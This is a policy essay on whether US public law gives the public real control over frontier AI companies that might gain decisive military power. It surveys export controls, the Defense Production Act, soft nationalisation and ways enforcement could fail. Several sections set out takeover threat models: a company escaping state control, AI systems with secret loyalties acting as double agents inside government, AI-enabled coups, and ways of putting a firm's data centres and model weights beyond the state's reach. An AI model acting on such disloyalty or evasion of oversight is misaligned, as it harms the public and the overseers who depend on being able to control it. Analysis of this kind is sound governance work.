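# Does existing public law make private control of decisive AI legitimate?

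## The legitimacy objection and the reply from existing law

A few private firms, most of them in the United States, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their executives decide what to train, when to release it and who may use it. Some writers expect these firms to build systems that could decide the outcome of a war. Whether a private company may hold such power at all is a question partly for political theory and partly for public law, which governs dealings between a state and those under its authority.

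The legitimacy objection holds that a private company may not legitimately control decisive AI, however well it would use the power. *Decisive power* is a capability large enough that its holder could defeat or disable the state that ought to control it. The reply from existing law is that the objection fails because AI companies are already subject to laws that elected government makes and enforces. Its proponents cite export controls, antitrust, corporate and criminal law, the security clearances that staff need for secret work, and the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the President direct industry for national defence. The dispute is mostly about systems that companies have not yet built.

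### The objection

A well-known source for the objection is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who now runs a hedge fund. In June 2024, as Fortune (2025) recounts, he published a 165-page monograph online under the title *Situational Awareness*. In premises, his argument runs:

1. Advanced AI may give whoever holds it decisive military power.
2. Only people whom the public authorises, and whom it can remove, may hold such power.
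3. The public neither authorises company executives nor can remove them.
4. Therefore company executives may not hold it.

Aschenbrenner bases the first premise on the speed of research. In the chapter of *Situational Awareness* on military competition, he supposes that superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans) would work as billions of automated scientists and engineers, who would make a century of military progress in less than a decade. He compares this to the Gulf War, in which, by his account, the American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years over Iraq, which then had the world's fourth-largest army. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, and Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give as large a military advantage, and that a lead of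 months might be enough if AI progress accelerates sharply.

The Gulf War was fought between states, but the objection depends on a company being able to overpower its own government. A firm with a highly capable model and no army would still have to turn research into weapons, which takes factories and time, and somebody would probably notice. Of the routes Aschenbrenner describes, hacking good enough to shut down a conventional military needs the least hardware. In *IV. The Project*, his chapter on a government AI programme, he extends the argument from rival states to private firms and calls it plausible that individual chief executives could overthrow the US government. He argues in a footnote that by that stage AI will have replaced most of a laboratory's employees, so the chief executive would not need their cooperation. That removes one obstacle to a coup but not the others. The first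 premise is a conjecture, so the objection works best as the conditional claim that if a company came to hold decisive power, it would have no right to it.

The chapter supports its second premise by appealing to settled practice. Democratic societies put the military under elected government, and superintelligence would at first be the most powerful military weapon, so it belongs under the same command. Aschenbrenner calls this a Burkean argument, after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century writer who trusted tried institutions over newly designed ones. He says the US military could already seize power if it wanted to, but the Constitution, the courts and officers who would refuse illegal orders hold it back, and these have lasted for hundreds of years. He adds that the special governance structures of AI laboratories collapsed at their first test, apparently referring to November 2023, when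 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, who returned within days. Aschenbrenner thus grants that the state already holds decisive power, and he finds this tolerable because of the institutions around it. A defender of the companies can argue that they operate within those institutions too.

Aschenbrenner argues least for the third premise. He mostly relies on the image of a "random" chief executive or nonprofit board with the nuclear button. He never says that the public must be able to remove whoever holds it; only the word "democratic" implies it. He also describes his main claim as a prediction that government will take charge of superintelligence, he thinks by 2027 or 2028, whether or not anyone approves. Setting the argument out in premises therefore makes it more of a moral argument than he intended.

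He would still involve the companies, but without giving them final command. He expects something like the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture between cloud providers, laboratories and the government. He notes that private firms make components for nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished one, so his plan would leave far more in private hands than the nuclear precedent does. He also does not think government possession settles everything. Congress and even the Vice President did not know about the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, and he suggests that the Senate should confirm the key officials of any AI equivalent.

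### The reply

The reply from existing law also has a simple structure:

1. Public law binds frontier AI companies, as it binds other firms.
2. Elected legislators made that law, and public officials and courts enforce it.
3. So the public controls whatever power the companies hold.
4. So the companies hold that power under public authority, and the objection fails.

The argument depends on the step to the third line, from "the law binds the company" to "the public controls the power". For most corporate power, that step is sound. An airline could kill hundreds of people through negligence, yet few would say that its executives hold an illegitimate power of life and death. Regulators can ground the fleet, and the airline cannot stop them. Binding the airline by law gives the public real control over it because the state is much stronger than the airline.

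A company with decisive power would be the exception, because the state would no longer be stronger. Even short of that, the appeal to existing law can fail in two ways. The statutes may not cover the conduct that matters, so a company can obey them all and still do as it likes with its most dangerous system. Or the statutes may cover that conduct, but officials may find out too late or lack the means to make the company comply. Aschenbrenner worries about the second kind of failure. *Situational Awareness* allows that regulation might suit a world where AI develops slowly, but predicts a period in which the situation changes every week and officials must make grave decisions on ambiguous data. He thinks careful evaluations and standards that pass through a bureaucracy would not keep up. His complaint is about speed and competence, and does not address who has authorised whom.

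### Law, force and right

The debate mixes three questions: whether the company is legally bound, whether the state can make it obey, and whether its obedience would make its power legitimate. A yes to one does not imply a yes to the others.

*Legal subordination* means that a state's laws bind a company and expose it to the state's orders and penalties. Reading the statutes is enough to establish it. A firm with its offices, staff and bank accounts in the United States plainly meets this test, though how much of its conduct those laws cover is a separate question.

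*Effective control* is the state's practical ability to make a company obey, whatever the law says. It depends on what officials know, how quickly they can act and what the company could do in response. A company with decisive power could defeat or disable the state, so the state could not have effective control over it. A defender of the companies can therefore reply that as long as the government can still compel them, none of them has the power that the objection is about. This reply is fair for the present, but it holds for the future only if the government can act before a company gains decisive power, which depends on the particular powers that officials have.

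Whether obedience makes power legitimate is a moral question on which theories of legitimacy differ. Even if a company does everything an official asks, the public may never have agreed that the company should own the capability, and the official may have had no lawful authority to ask.

Critics and defenders often talk past each other because they answer one of these questions with evidence about another. Aschenbrenner's coup scenario is about effective control, his comparison with the military is about legitimacy, and a list of statutes establishes legal subordination. A critic who describes the coup and a defender who cites the statutes have not yet disagreed, because they are addressing different questions.

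### Law that acts before and law that acts after

Effective control would end once a company held decisive power, so it matters when each law applies. *Prior control* is law that applies before someone builds or uses a capability, such as a licensing or testing requirement. *Enforcement after the fact* is law that applies once someone has done wrong, through prosecution, damages or an order to break up a company.

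Export licensing is a clear case of prior control. On 26 August 2022 the Commerce Department told the chipmaker Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence, with immediate effect, to sell certain chips to China and Russia. The department did not have to show that any chip had done harm. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, has instead acted after models were built. In several settlements over data security, it made companies delete models they had developed from illegally collected data.

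Enforcing the law after the fact also prevents some violations, because people who expect punishment tend to behave. But this deterrent depends on the state still being able to punish them. An executive considering using decisive power against the government would have little reason to fear a trial that the government could no longer hold. The rule on nuclear weapons reflects the same reasoning. The law prohibits companies from owning warheads rather than relying on the murder statute to deter their use.

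### What the statutes reach

The fullest inventory of the relevant American powers comes from the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) asked whether the US government could use existing statutes to track and license the hardware for frontier AI and the creation and dissemination of frontier models. They concluded that a robust regime "would almost certainly require new legislation", even though they had deliberately included powers that officials are unlikely to use or that courts might well reject.

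The table lists the main instruments in the memo's inventory, which ranks them by likely usefulness. The last column sorts them by timing, which the memo does not do.

| Instrument | What it reaches | Who wields it | Before or after the event |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Production Act, Title VII | Information from companies; voluntary agreements between them | President; Commerce Department for information | Before, but it informs and does not forbid |
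| Defense Production Act, Title I | Which contracts firms fill first; allocation of materials, services and facilities | President, through six agencies | Before |
| Export Administration Regulations | Exports of chips, unpublished software and data; work by US persons that supports certain foreign military uses | Commerce Department | Before |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Transactions that involve a foreign country or national, in a declared emergency | President | Before |
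| Conditions on federal contracts | Companies that take federal contracts | President and purchasing agencies | Before |
| Review of foreign investment | Foreign stakes in US companies with critical technology | An inter-agency committee; the President can block a deal | Before, or by unwinding a deal |
| Atomic Energy Act | Data on the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons | Energy Department; Attorney General through the courts | Both |
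| Biological and chemical weapons statutes | Knowingly making such weapons or helping others to | Federal government, through the courts | Mostly after; injunctions can come before |
| FTC Act | Unfair or deceptive practices; studies of an industry | FTC | Mostly after |
| Antitrust law | Conduct that restricts competition | Justice Department and FTC | Mostly after |

The memo does not cover general criminal law, corporate law or security clearances, which the reply also cites. Criminal and corporate law apply mainly after someone has acted, while clearances restrict in advance who may see secret material. The reply is concerned with enforcing antitrust law, but Bullock and colleagues mostly discuss not enforcing it, so that laboratories could agree on shared safety standards without fear of a lawsuit.

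Two of the memo's entries, written in July 2024, are now out of date. The memo listed the information power in the Defense Production Act as already in use, because President Biden's order on AI, Executive Order 14110, relied on it to make developers report on their training runs, security and safety tests. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The memo also expected the Act itself to expire in September 2025. According to Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), in December 2025 Congress moved the expiry date from 30 January to 30 September 2026, with certain provisions exempt. The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) reports that Congress has extended defence production authority again in a stopgap funding law, which was signed on 2 September according to the White House's *Congressional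 Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). The new expiry date is probably 11 December 2026, the date that neighbouring extensions carry in a draft from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026). The Act has stayed in use, and CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* reports the most recent example, a plan to spend $150 million under it on petrol and diesel production.

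These short renewals support the reply by giving elected legislators a regular say over the President's powers, which believers in public control should want. But they also weaken it, because a power the reply depends on could lapse if Congress fails to agree on a bill about something else.

Many of the instruments that act early apply only when there is an export, a foreign investor, a federal contract or a declared emergency. A company that trains a model in the United States with private American money, and keeps it for its own use, can avoid several of them. No instrument plainly gives the government power to forbid this, and the closest candidates would need to be read broadly. In theory the President could use Title I to order a company to put other work ahead of a dangerous model, which Bullock and colleagues call an unprecedentedly aggressive use of the statute. A never-used clause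 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the President close or seize certain electronic devices in an emergency, and it might extend to data centres.

This does not refute the reply outright, because Bullock and colleagues measured the statutes against a full licensing system, and a public might control an industry with less. But a licence is a form of prior control, and a defender of the companies needs prior control if the power in question is decisive. Filling the gap by reading old statutes broadly raises a further difficulty. According to the memo, in the vast majority of cases a President should not create a licensing system for a transformative technology without Congress. A President who did so would gain control over the companies, but on authority that Congress arguably never gave, whereas the reply promised control through laws made by elected legislators.

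## The case that AI companies are already under public control

A defender of the companies can accept that the statutes have gaps and still argue that the public is in control. Governments usually control an important industry by buying from it, inspecting it, restricting its customers and adding requirements when they become worried, rather than through a single licensing law. Two works provide most of the material for this view. Cheng and Katzke (2024), of the research group Convergence Analysis, predict in *Soft Nationalization* that the US government will come to control AI companies without owning them. The philosopher Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, tentatively argues for letting companies develop artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work) under rules that government sets. Neither work sets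 out to answer the legitimacy objection, so the strongest form of the reply is a reconstruction that combines their claims with an argument about state force that neither spells out.

### Control without ownership

Cheng and Katzke wrote partly in answer to Aschenbrenner, who forecast a single government-led AI project. They think that outcome is unlikely. They define total nationalisation as the state taking full ownership and control of an industry. In soft nationalisation, the state uses policies to gain influence and can leave the owners in place. They sort these policies, or levers, into thirteen sets, each with lighter and heavier options.

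| What the lever acts on | A light form | A heavy form |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oversight | Monitoring data and incident reports | Officials stationed permanently in the company |
| Management | Government advisers | Government choice of executives |
| Joint projects | One-off contracts | Merger of a laboratory into a federal agency |
| Development | Reports on large training runs | A ban on research above a set threshold |
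| Customers | Disclosure of major customers | A government agency as sole distributor |
| Uses | Reports of misuse | A ban on some applications |
| Computing power | A register of large clusters | Public ownership of clusters |
| Staff | Security clearances | Compulsory government employment |
| Research findings | Export controls on research | Government ownership of the intellectual property |
| Cybersecurity | Incident reports | Test attacks by government agencies |
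| Containment | Isolated test environments | A switch with which an agency can shut a system down |
| Shares | A stake of 10 to 25 per cent | Purchase of the whole company |
| Profits | Limits on moving profits abroad | A cap on investors' returns |

Many of these controls have precedents in other industries. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at power plants, and in 2008 the government installed new leaders at the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

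Cheng and Katzke expect officials to combine levers and to use more forceful ones as their security worries grow. They illustrate this with three invented scenarios. In 2027, China and Saudi Arabia lure away American researchers with salaries in the tens of millions of dollars, and the government restricts researchers' travel and posts liaison officers in the laboratories. In 2029, the government demands security clearances, seats on company boards and permits for advanced chips after receiving intelligence about Chinese drone swarms. In 2035, a biotechnology start-up finds a way of modelling viruses that makes it easy to design bioweapons, and the government buys the company, takes over its staff and bans similar research elsewhere.

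Cheng and Katzke give three reasons why the government would usually stop short of owning AI companies. First, American policymakers tend to credit private competition for the country's technological lead and would fear losing that lead. Second, a takeover would be hard to carry out. Google, Microsoft and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion when the paper was written, and their AI laboratories were closely tied to their other businesses. Their shareholders would also resist. Third, and most important, they think some combination of policy levers would satisfy the government's security concerns in nearly every scenario, so it would take over a company only as a last resort.

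This is a forecast, and Cheng and Katzke left the legality of each lever to later work. Bullock and colleagues' inventory suggests that several of the heavier measures would need new legislation. The list therefore shows that a government *could* control AI companies without owning them, but the reply is that it already does. The bioweapon scenario is also a problem for the reply, because the government in it decides that the capability is too dangerous for any private company to hold, which is very close to the legitimacy objection's conclusion about decisive AI.

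Part of the forecast has come true since 2024. In June 2026 The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* described soft nationalisation as already under way in the United States and predicted three stages. Officials would first gain visibility through reports and tests of models. They would then attach conditions to the release and use of dangerous systems. Finally, defence and intelligence agencies would build the companies' models into their own work and claim priority in a crisis. Seizure would become a serious option only if these stages failed or after a disaster.

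By this account, the country had partly reached the first stage. An executive order that June rejected licensing but set up a voluntary 30-day route for companies to give the government access to new models before release. A voluntary scheme can still be evidence of public control if companies take part because they expect worse treatment when they refuse. The Cairo Review cites reports that several AI executives now believe the government expects early access. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* likewise argues that governments have informal influence beyond the levers in *Soft Nationalization*. Officials have also given at least one direct order. In June 2026, as RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* recounts, the Commerce Secretary told Anthropic to suspend foreign access to two models, and Anthropic complied.

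### Bostrom's case for companies under law

Cheng and Katzke do not say whether such control would be good. Bostrom thinks private development has advantages over a state project. In his model, one or more companies develop AGI and sell shares as widely as possible, including to foreigners and foreign governments. They strengthen their internal governance and work within rules set by their host country. In a preface to a later version, Bostrom calls this "basically the status quo" and adds that he does not hold the view with great conviction.

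Under the open global investment model, the host government keeps considerable power over AI companies. It could stop a company from selling a product that officials thought unsafe, vet its technical staff, or halt work on more advanced models until the company met safety standards. In the online discussion of *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, a commenter who appears to be Bostrom comes closest to arguing that existing law already provides public control. He writes that government would regulate AGI companies "just like other corporations", and probably more intensely.

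Bostrom's best example is the defence industry. The US government typically owns no part of Lockheed Martin or Boeing, yet he argues that it controls them more closely than it does most private firms. It is their main customer. It decides who gets a security clearance and what technical information they may share with foreigners, and it places its own employees in their factories to monitor production. Under the Defense Production Act, it can make them put its orders first, and it can also block foreign investors from buying control. Aschenbrenner uses the same companies as a model for his own proposal, so both hold that a state can command a weapons maker without owning it. But a defence contractor sells nearly all its weapons to one buyer, which can ruin it by buying elsewhere. An AI company with millions of private customers depends much less on government contracts, so the government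 has less of the leverage that makes the example persuasive.

Bostrom also challenges the assumption that a state project would represent people better than a company. Americans make up about 4.2 per cent of the world's population, so an AGI project owned by the US government would exclude the other 95.8 per cent from ownership and influence. He compares the two arrangements by Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has an equal share) to 1 (one person has everything). A project in which every American had an equal stake, and no one else had any, would score about 0.96. He estimates the figure for share ownership worldwide at 0.90 to 0.92, which is slightly less unequal.

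The comparison has some force against anyone who thinks a state project would be legitimate because it is inclusive. If decisive AI would affect everyone, it is not obvious why American voters alone should authorise whoever holds it. But the Gini figures measure how widely people hold stakes, while the legitimacy objection is about who may give orders and who can remove the people giving them. A citizen without savings can vote in American elections but not at a shareholders' meeting. In Bostrom's own illustration, some shares also carry one vote and others a thousand, so votes could be much more concentrated than wealth.

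Forethought's *AGI and World Government* takes the opposite view, that governments have far more legitimacy than companies to exercise political power. It warns that AGI built by a private company would by default serve either the chief executive, who could become an autocrat, or the company's governance structure. If it served the governance structure, the largest shareholders would hold power. They are probably a small part of society, and the chief executive might still outwit them.

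Bostrom answers this kind of argument by doubting that a national project would stay under democratic control, and like Aschenbrenner he cites the secrecy of the Manhattan Project. He also thinks that private development under regulation creates a double veto, since the company can decline to build a system and the government can forbid it, while in a state project only the government would have a veto. The second point is a good argument for separating the developer from the regulator, provided the regulator can see what the developer is doing and stop it, but it does not show that shareholders are entitled to the power. Bostrom allows that a body owned jointly by governments, like the satellite consortium Intelsat, might seem more legitimate to some countries than a company would.

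### What stands behind a legal order

The government's veto is effective only if the government can enforce it. Neither Bostrom nor Cheng and Katzke describes how enforcement would work, so the following account is a reconstruction. Suppose a court lawfully orders a company to stop training a model, and the executives refuse.

1. The court fines the company. If it does not pay, the court can order its banks to hand over the money. Banks need the government's permission to operate and have little reason to protect one customer.
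2. The court can send officers to arrest the executives for defying it. Engineers who keep the training run going risk arrest too, and most of them could find other work.
3. Officers can enter the data centre and switch off or seize the machines. A large data centre is a conspicuous building that cannot move. If a cloud provider owns it, the court can direct its order at the provider, which has other customers and would probably rather not join the fight.
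4. Officials can have the electricity cut off and block deliveries of new chips.

The company's lawyers and security guards could delay these steps, but without an army the company could not defeat them. Step 3 or the loss of electricity would stop the training run at that site even if every executive refused to comply. The government would usually not need to go that far, because the executives know they would lose.

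AI companies' dependence on suppliers strengthens the government's position. The Cairo Review points out that these companies rely on cloud contracts, chip purchases and energy deals. It also cites reports that Amazon's cloud business alerted US officials to a possible way around the safeguards on one of Anthropic's models. A cloud provider can report on an AI company to the government as well as cut off its access to computers.

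Even now, officers who seize a data centre may not get every copy of a model, because its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, are a file that someone can copy. A copy in another country will run on any sufficiently large cluster there. The state's control over a company therefore depends more on hardware than on software.

Much more capable AI would loosen some of these dependences sooner than others:

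- **Staff** would probably go first, if AI replaced most of them as Aschenbrenner expects. Officers could still arrest the executives, but an AI system that was already running might carry on without them.
- **Bank accounts** would matter less if the company could earn and spend money through foreign firms, or if it had already bought what it needed.
- **Chips** give the government a hold on growth more than on existing power. A company that lost its suppliers could go on using the chips it had for years.
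- **Buildings and electricity** would probably last longest. Even a very capable AI system would need people or robots to build a power station, and construction takes time and is hard to hide. On-site generators would get round the grid, but most would still need fuel.

All of this assumes officials remain willing and able to act. They might hesitate if their agencies depended on the company's models. A company that could disable the police or the armed forces would not need to free itself separately from each thing it depends on.

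A company can also weaken the backstop lawfully and without any advance in AI, and Bostrom recommends some ways to do so. To reassure investors that the US government will not confiscate the company, he suggests spreading its data centres across several countries and keeping some intellectual property, including model weights, abroad. He also describes a system in which American data centres would run only while enough foreign governments kept sending coded messages of consent. He wants the host government to keep its power to regulate the company but give up much of its power to take it over. These powers are hard to separate in practice, because if officials could not seize a data centre to own it, they could not seize it to enforce a safety order either. The government could still arrest the executives, but it would have lost its surest means of stopping the machines.

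### What ownership would add

One argument against state ownership of AI companies rests on proportionality. Many constitutional courts require a government that interferes with a right to use the mildest measure that will achieve its aim. Taking over a company is a severe interference. If contracts, inspections and enforceable orders already give the public control, supporters of state ownership need a reason other than control. No single source sets out this argument in full. Cheng and Katzke come close when they treat total nationalisation as a last resort, but they are predicting what officials will do and take no view on what justice requires.

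The argument holds only if its condition is met. It also addresses a narrower question than the legitimacy objection does, because a critic can deny companies final command and still accept private ownership, as Aschenbrenner roughly does. So the test is whether public ownership would give the public any control that existing law cannot.

Direct command is the most obvious candidate. A regulator can forbid a release, but a majority owner can replace the chief executive and redirect the research. That direct control matters more when events move quickly. Bostrom accepts that traditional regulation would fail to keep pace with very rapid AI progress. He compares the problem to a military campaign, in which commanders must use their own judgement. He proposes bringing officials closer to the company through regular meetings, government representatives on site or a formal partnership. Companies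 could agree to these arrangements under existing law, but it is much less clear that the government could impose them on a company that refused.

A small government shareholding would not give the public control of an AI company. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported in June 2026 that President Trump was open to partial government ownership of AI companies. A month later, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) cited a *Financial Times* report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had suggested a 5 per cent stake. A stake of that size would bring in money but would not let the government outvote the other shareholders unless its shares carried special rights. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed something closer to control. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026), which opposes his bill, describes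 it as a one-off tax of 50 per cent on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. The government would use its votes and board seats to block decisions it thought harmful and promote those it thought beneficial. The public's control would come from that voting power, and Congress could grant an agency much the same veto without taking any shares.

Access is easier to get without ownership. The government can buy the use of a model, as it buys aircraft, and The Cairo Review cites reports that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos model by June 2026. Existing law is less reliable when the seller refuses or attaches conditions. Earlier that year, Anthropic and the Pentagon were in a dispute because the company would not allow its model to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. If the government owned the model, it could drop such conditions.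 Whether that is a reason for or against public ownership depends on whether one trusts the government more than the company.

The government can already enforce secrecy at companies that do classified work by requiring clearances and secure buildings. It has less power over research that a company pays for itself and does not export. Government ownership would give it that power, but could also hide the work from elected legislators, so it might not make control of AI more legitimate.

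Public ownership could also weaken the controls that the public already has. Tech Policy Press' *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* warns that a state which owns part of an AI company may become less willing to investigate it, apply product liability rules or break it up. An AI company might even offer the state shares in the hope of gentler treatment. The argument from proportion demands a further justification for public ownership, and there may still be good reasons for it that have little to do with command. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* argues that public ownership would replace competition with scientific cooperation and let society limit the resources used for training according to public benefit.

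The argument is therefore stronger as a case against nationalisation than as support for the claim that AI companies are already under public control. Where current powers fall short, Congress could pass a licensing statute without changing who owns the companies. But the possibility of such a statute does not show that the companies are under public control now.

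## The case that decisive power would outrun enforcement

A government that can freeze a company's accounts and switch off its machines controls that company only as long as it can do so in time. In *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026), a post on her blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra argues that a leading AI company could escape its government's control fairly quickly. Cotra is a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do.

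### How a short lead could become a large gap

Cotra begins by arguing that people will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. Software developers already rely on it to find and patch flaws before someone else's AI exploits them. Auditors may come to need it against automated fraud, and armies against other armies' AI. This dependence is less dangerous while several suppliers sell systems of similar quality, because a customer who distrusts one can use another to check it. Cotra thinks this is roughly true today. She calls ChatGPT and Claude fairly interchangeable, and says Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of each other for the past couple of years.

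Cotra worries that those few months would matter far more if AI greatly sped up AI research. Each model would help produce a better successor sooner, so the leader would make far more progress in the same amount of time. She sees a good chance that a company a few months ahead, at about the time AI matches human AI researchers, would soon have systems vastly more powerful than its competitors'. Nobody else's AI could then check those systems. "We might be forced to rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude," she writes.

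She describes two ways this could give the company power over the state. It might sell its systems to the police and the armed forces, which would come to depend on them. If it had trained those systems to put its chief executive or its own values above the chain of command, double agents would in effect be running the government. Or it might keep its best systems to itself and use them to develop weapons that threatened the US military.

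Selling to the state is the easier route, since the government would have invited the systems in. A company that kept its systems to itself would still have to build the weapons. Cotra covers that step in a single sentence, calling it plausible and saying it depends on how quickly AI improves.

### Why seizing power has needed cooperation

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the fact that even dictators rely on other people. Soldiers, officials and workers can all refuse to cooperate, and this spreads power through a society. In an interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson gives the example of Ghana, where a military government handed power back to a more democratic one because so many parts of society were dissatisfied with military rule. If AI could do the work of the people who refused, their refusal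 would matter much less.

The report identifies three risk factors. The first is *singular loyalty*, where an institution's AI workforce openly obeys a single leader. The second is *secret loyalty*, where AI systems appear to serve an institution but actually serve someone else. The third is *exclusive access*, where a few people control capabilities in areas such as weapons development, strategy and hacking that nobody else can match. The loyalty risks matter most once governments and armed forces have given AI important roles, but exclusive access is dangerous even if they haven't. All three require AI far more capable than anything that existed when the report came out in April 2025.

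Forethought's researchers expect fewer companies to have the most capable AI, because fewer will be able to afford the largest training runs and the first to automate its research may get far ahead of the others. They also expect fewer people within each company to have access. Managers may restrict a dangerous model to a handful of people on security grounds. Hundreds of researchers now need the best models to do their jobs, but a company that had automated those jobs would have less reason to give access to anyone but its leaders.

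Much of this could happen lawfully, which is a problem for the reply from existing law. In one of the report's scenarios, a company trains an AI engineer to follow any legal instruction, so the AI will carry out unethical orders that lawmakers did not foresee. Davidson adds in the interview that current law might allow the military to build robots that simply obey the commander-in-chief. The report treats presidents and generals as no less a risk than chief executives. It advises governments against merging AI development into one central project unless they need to do so to reduce other risks, so it gives little support to the view that state ownership would make decisive AI safe.

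### Four ways enforcement could fail

Cotra and Forethought describe several different breakdowns, and each depends on its own assumptions.

Enforcement may be too slow. A court or an agency could reach the right decision about a system after the company has already replaced it with a much more powerful one. This argument assumes that capabilities grow faster than legal procedure moves, and that no temporary measure can restrain the company in the meantime. But judges can issue emergency orders within days, and in June 2026 Anthropic suspended foreign access to two models on the Commerce Secretary's instruction, without waiting for a trial.

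*Officials may not know* that there is anything to stop. This assumes that the company's most capable systems run only inside the company, and that no employee, supplier or outside test reveals what they can do. A company could build up a hidden lead even at an ordinary pace of progress. Forethought noted in 2025 that companies had no duty to disclose publicly what their internal models could do. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that policymakers find it hard to tell how fast AI is progressing because most research happens inside the laboratories.

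A company may not know either. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of the prospectus for Anthropic's planned share sale. In October the company warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration in its own research until afterwards. In November it added that this had already happened. Officials might therefore learn little even from an honest company. But the admission also supports the reply from existing law, because securities law requires a company to publish a prospectus before it sells shares to the public.

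*Officials may depend on the company*. They might know about a violation and have time to act, but hold back because the penalty would do too much harm. If one company's AI ran the country's cyber defences, shutting the company down would leave the country exposed. This assumes that agencies have built the system deeply into their work and that no rival could replace it in time. Such dependence could arise without the company planning it or its AI being disloyal. Governments have faced a milder version of the problem with banks that were too important to close.

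Finally, *the company may be able to resist*. It would need a way to defeat or disable the forces the state sent against it, people or machines willing to do so, and protection for its own data centres. This case requires the most of the four, and it is the only one in which the company holds decisive power in the full sense. Showing that no AI company could beat the US Army would answer only the fear of resistance, because officials who are late, ignorant or dependent could still fail to enforce the law against an unarmed company.

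### A worked illustration

In an example with invented numbers, two companies are three months apart, and research speeds up to ten times its ordinary pace once a company's AI reaches a certain level. The leader reaches that level on 1 January and the follower on 1 April. During those three months, the leader makes 30 months of ordinary progress. If both then continue at ten times the ordinary pace, they stay three months apart on the calendar, but the gap between their systems has grown from three months of ordinary progress to 30. If the leader's pace keeps rising, the gap grows further.

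A major court case takes longer than that. The Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020. The judge ruled against the company about 45 months later, in August 2024, and still had to decide the remedy. The table shows how much ordinary progress would fit into each period at different speeds.

| Pace of research | Three-month lead | 30-day government review | 45-month court case |
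| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 3 months | 1 month | Nearly 4 years |
| Twice as fast | 6 months | 2 months | 7.5 years |
| Ten times as fast | 30 months | 10 months | 37.5 years |

Even at the ordinary pace in the top row, a full trial was too slow to govern any particular AI model, since ChatGPT did not exist when the Google case began. Faster research would matter more for the quicker instruments. A 30-day review before release, like the voluntary one that the government set up in June 2026, seems short now, but if research moved ten times as fast, a company could make most of a year's progress at today's pace during the review.

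However, months of progress do not measure force. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI) describes what changed in two years. In late 2023, Claude was a chatbot that could not look at a photo or search the web. By late 2025, according to Anthropic, it could work alone for more than 30 hours and build an office messaging app. A somewhat larger gap could be overwhelming in a contest between hackers, but would do little by itself to produce tanks.

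The example also compares the leader with another company, but enforcement depends on the gap between the leader and the state. A government that could buy only the follower's systems would be 30 months behind. A government with early access to the leader's own models might not be behind, unless the leader hid its best model or had made it disloyal.

### How fast research is moving

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest outside look at the pace of research. A small team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal test scores, computing and staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The team estimated that the company's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using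 AI to speed up its own development?* gives the 95 per cent confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8.

The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively estimated that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*.

The figure of 1.9 is uncertain. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may have been slower. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers have to take much on trust. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to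 speed up.

Anthropic's statements support the same conclusion, though less consistently. Its safety policy sets a threshold at which AI helps the company make two years of baseline progress in one. In its August risk report, Anthropic said leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than 2x. According to Zinner, METR used the private version of that report to calculate an acceleration of 1.97x.

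METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its threshold by then. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on observations of current models. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the safety document published with that model, it had said that it did not think the model met the threshold, though it was unsure. The two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research, but outsiders cannot inspect the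 basis for the company's forecast.

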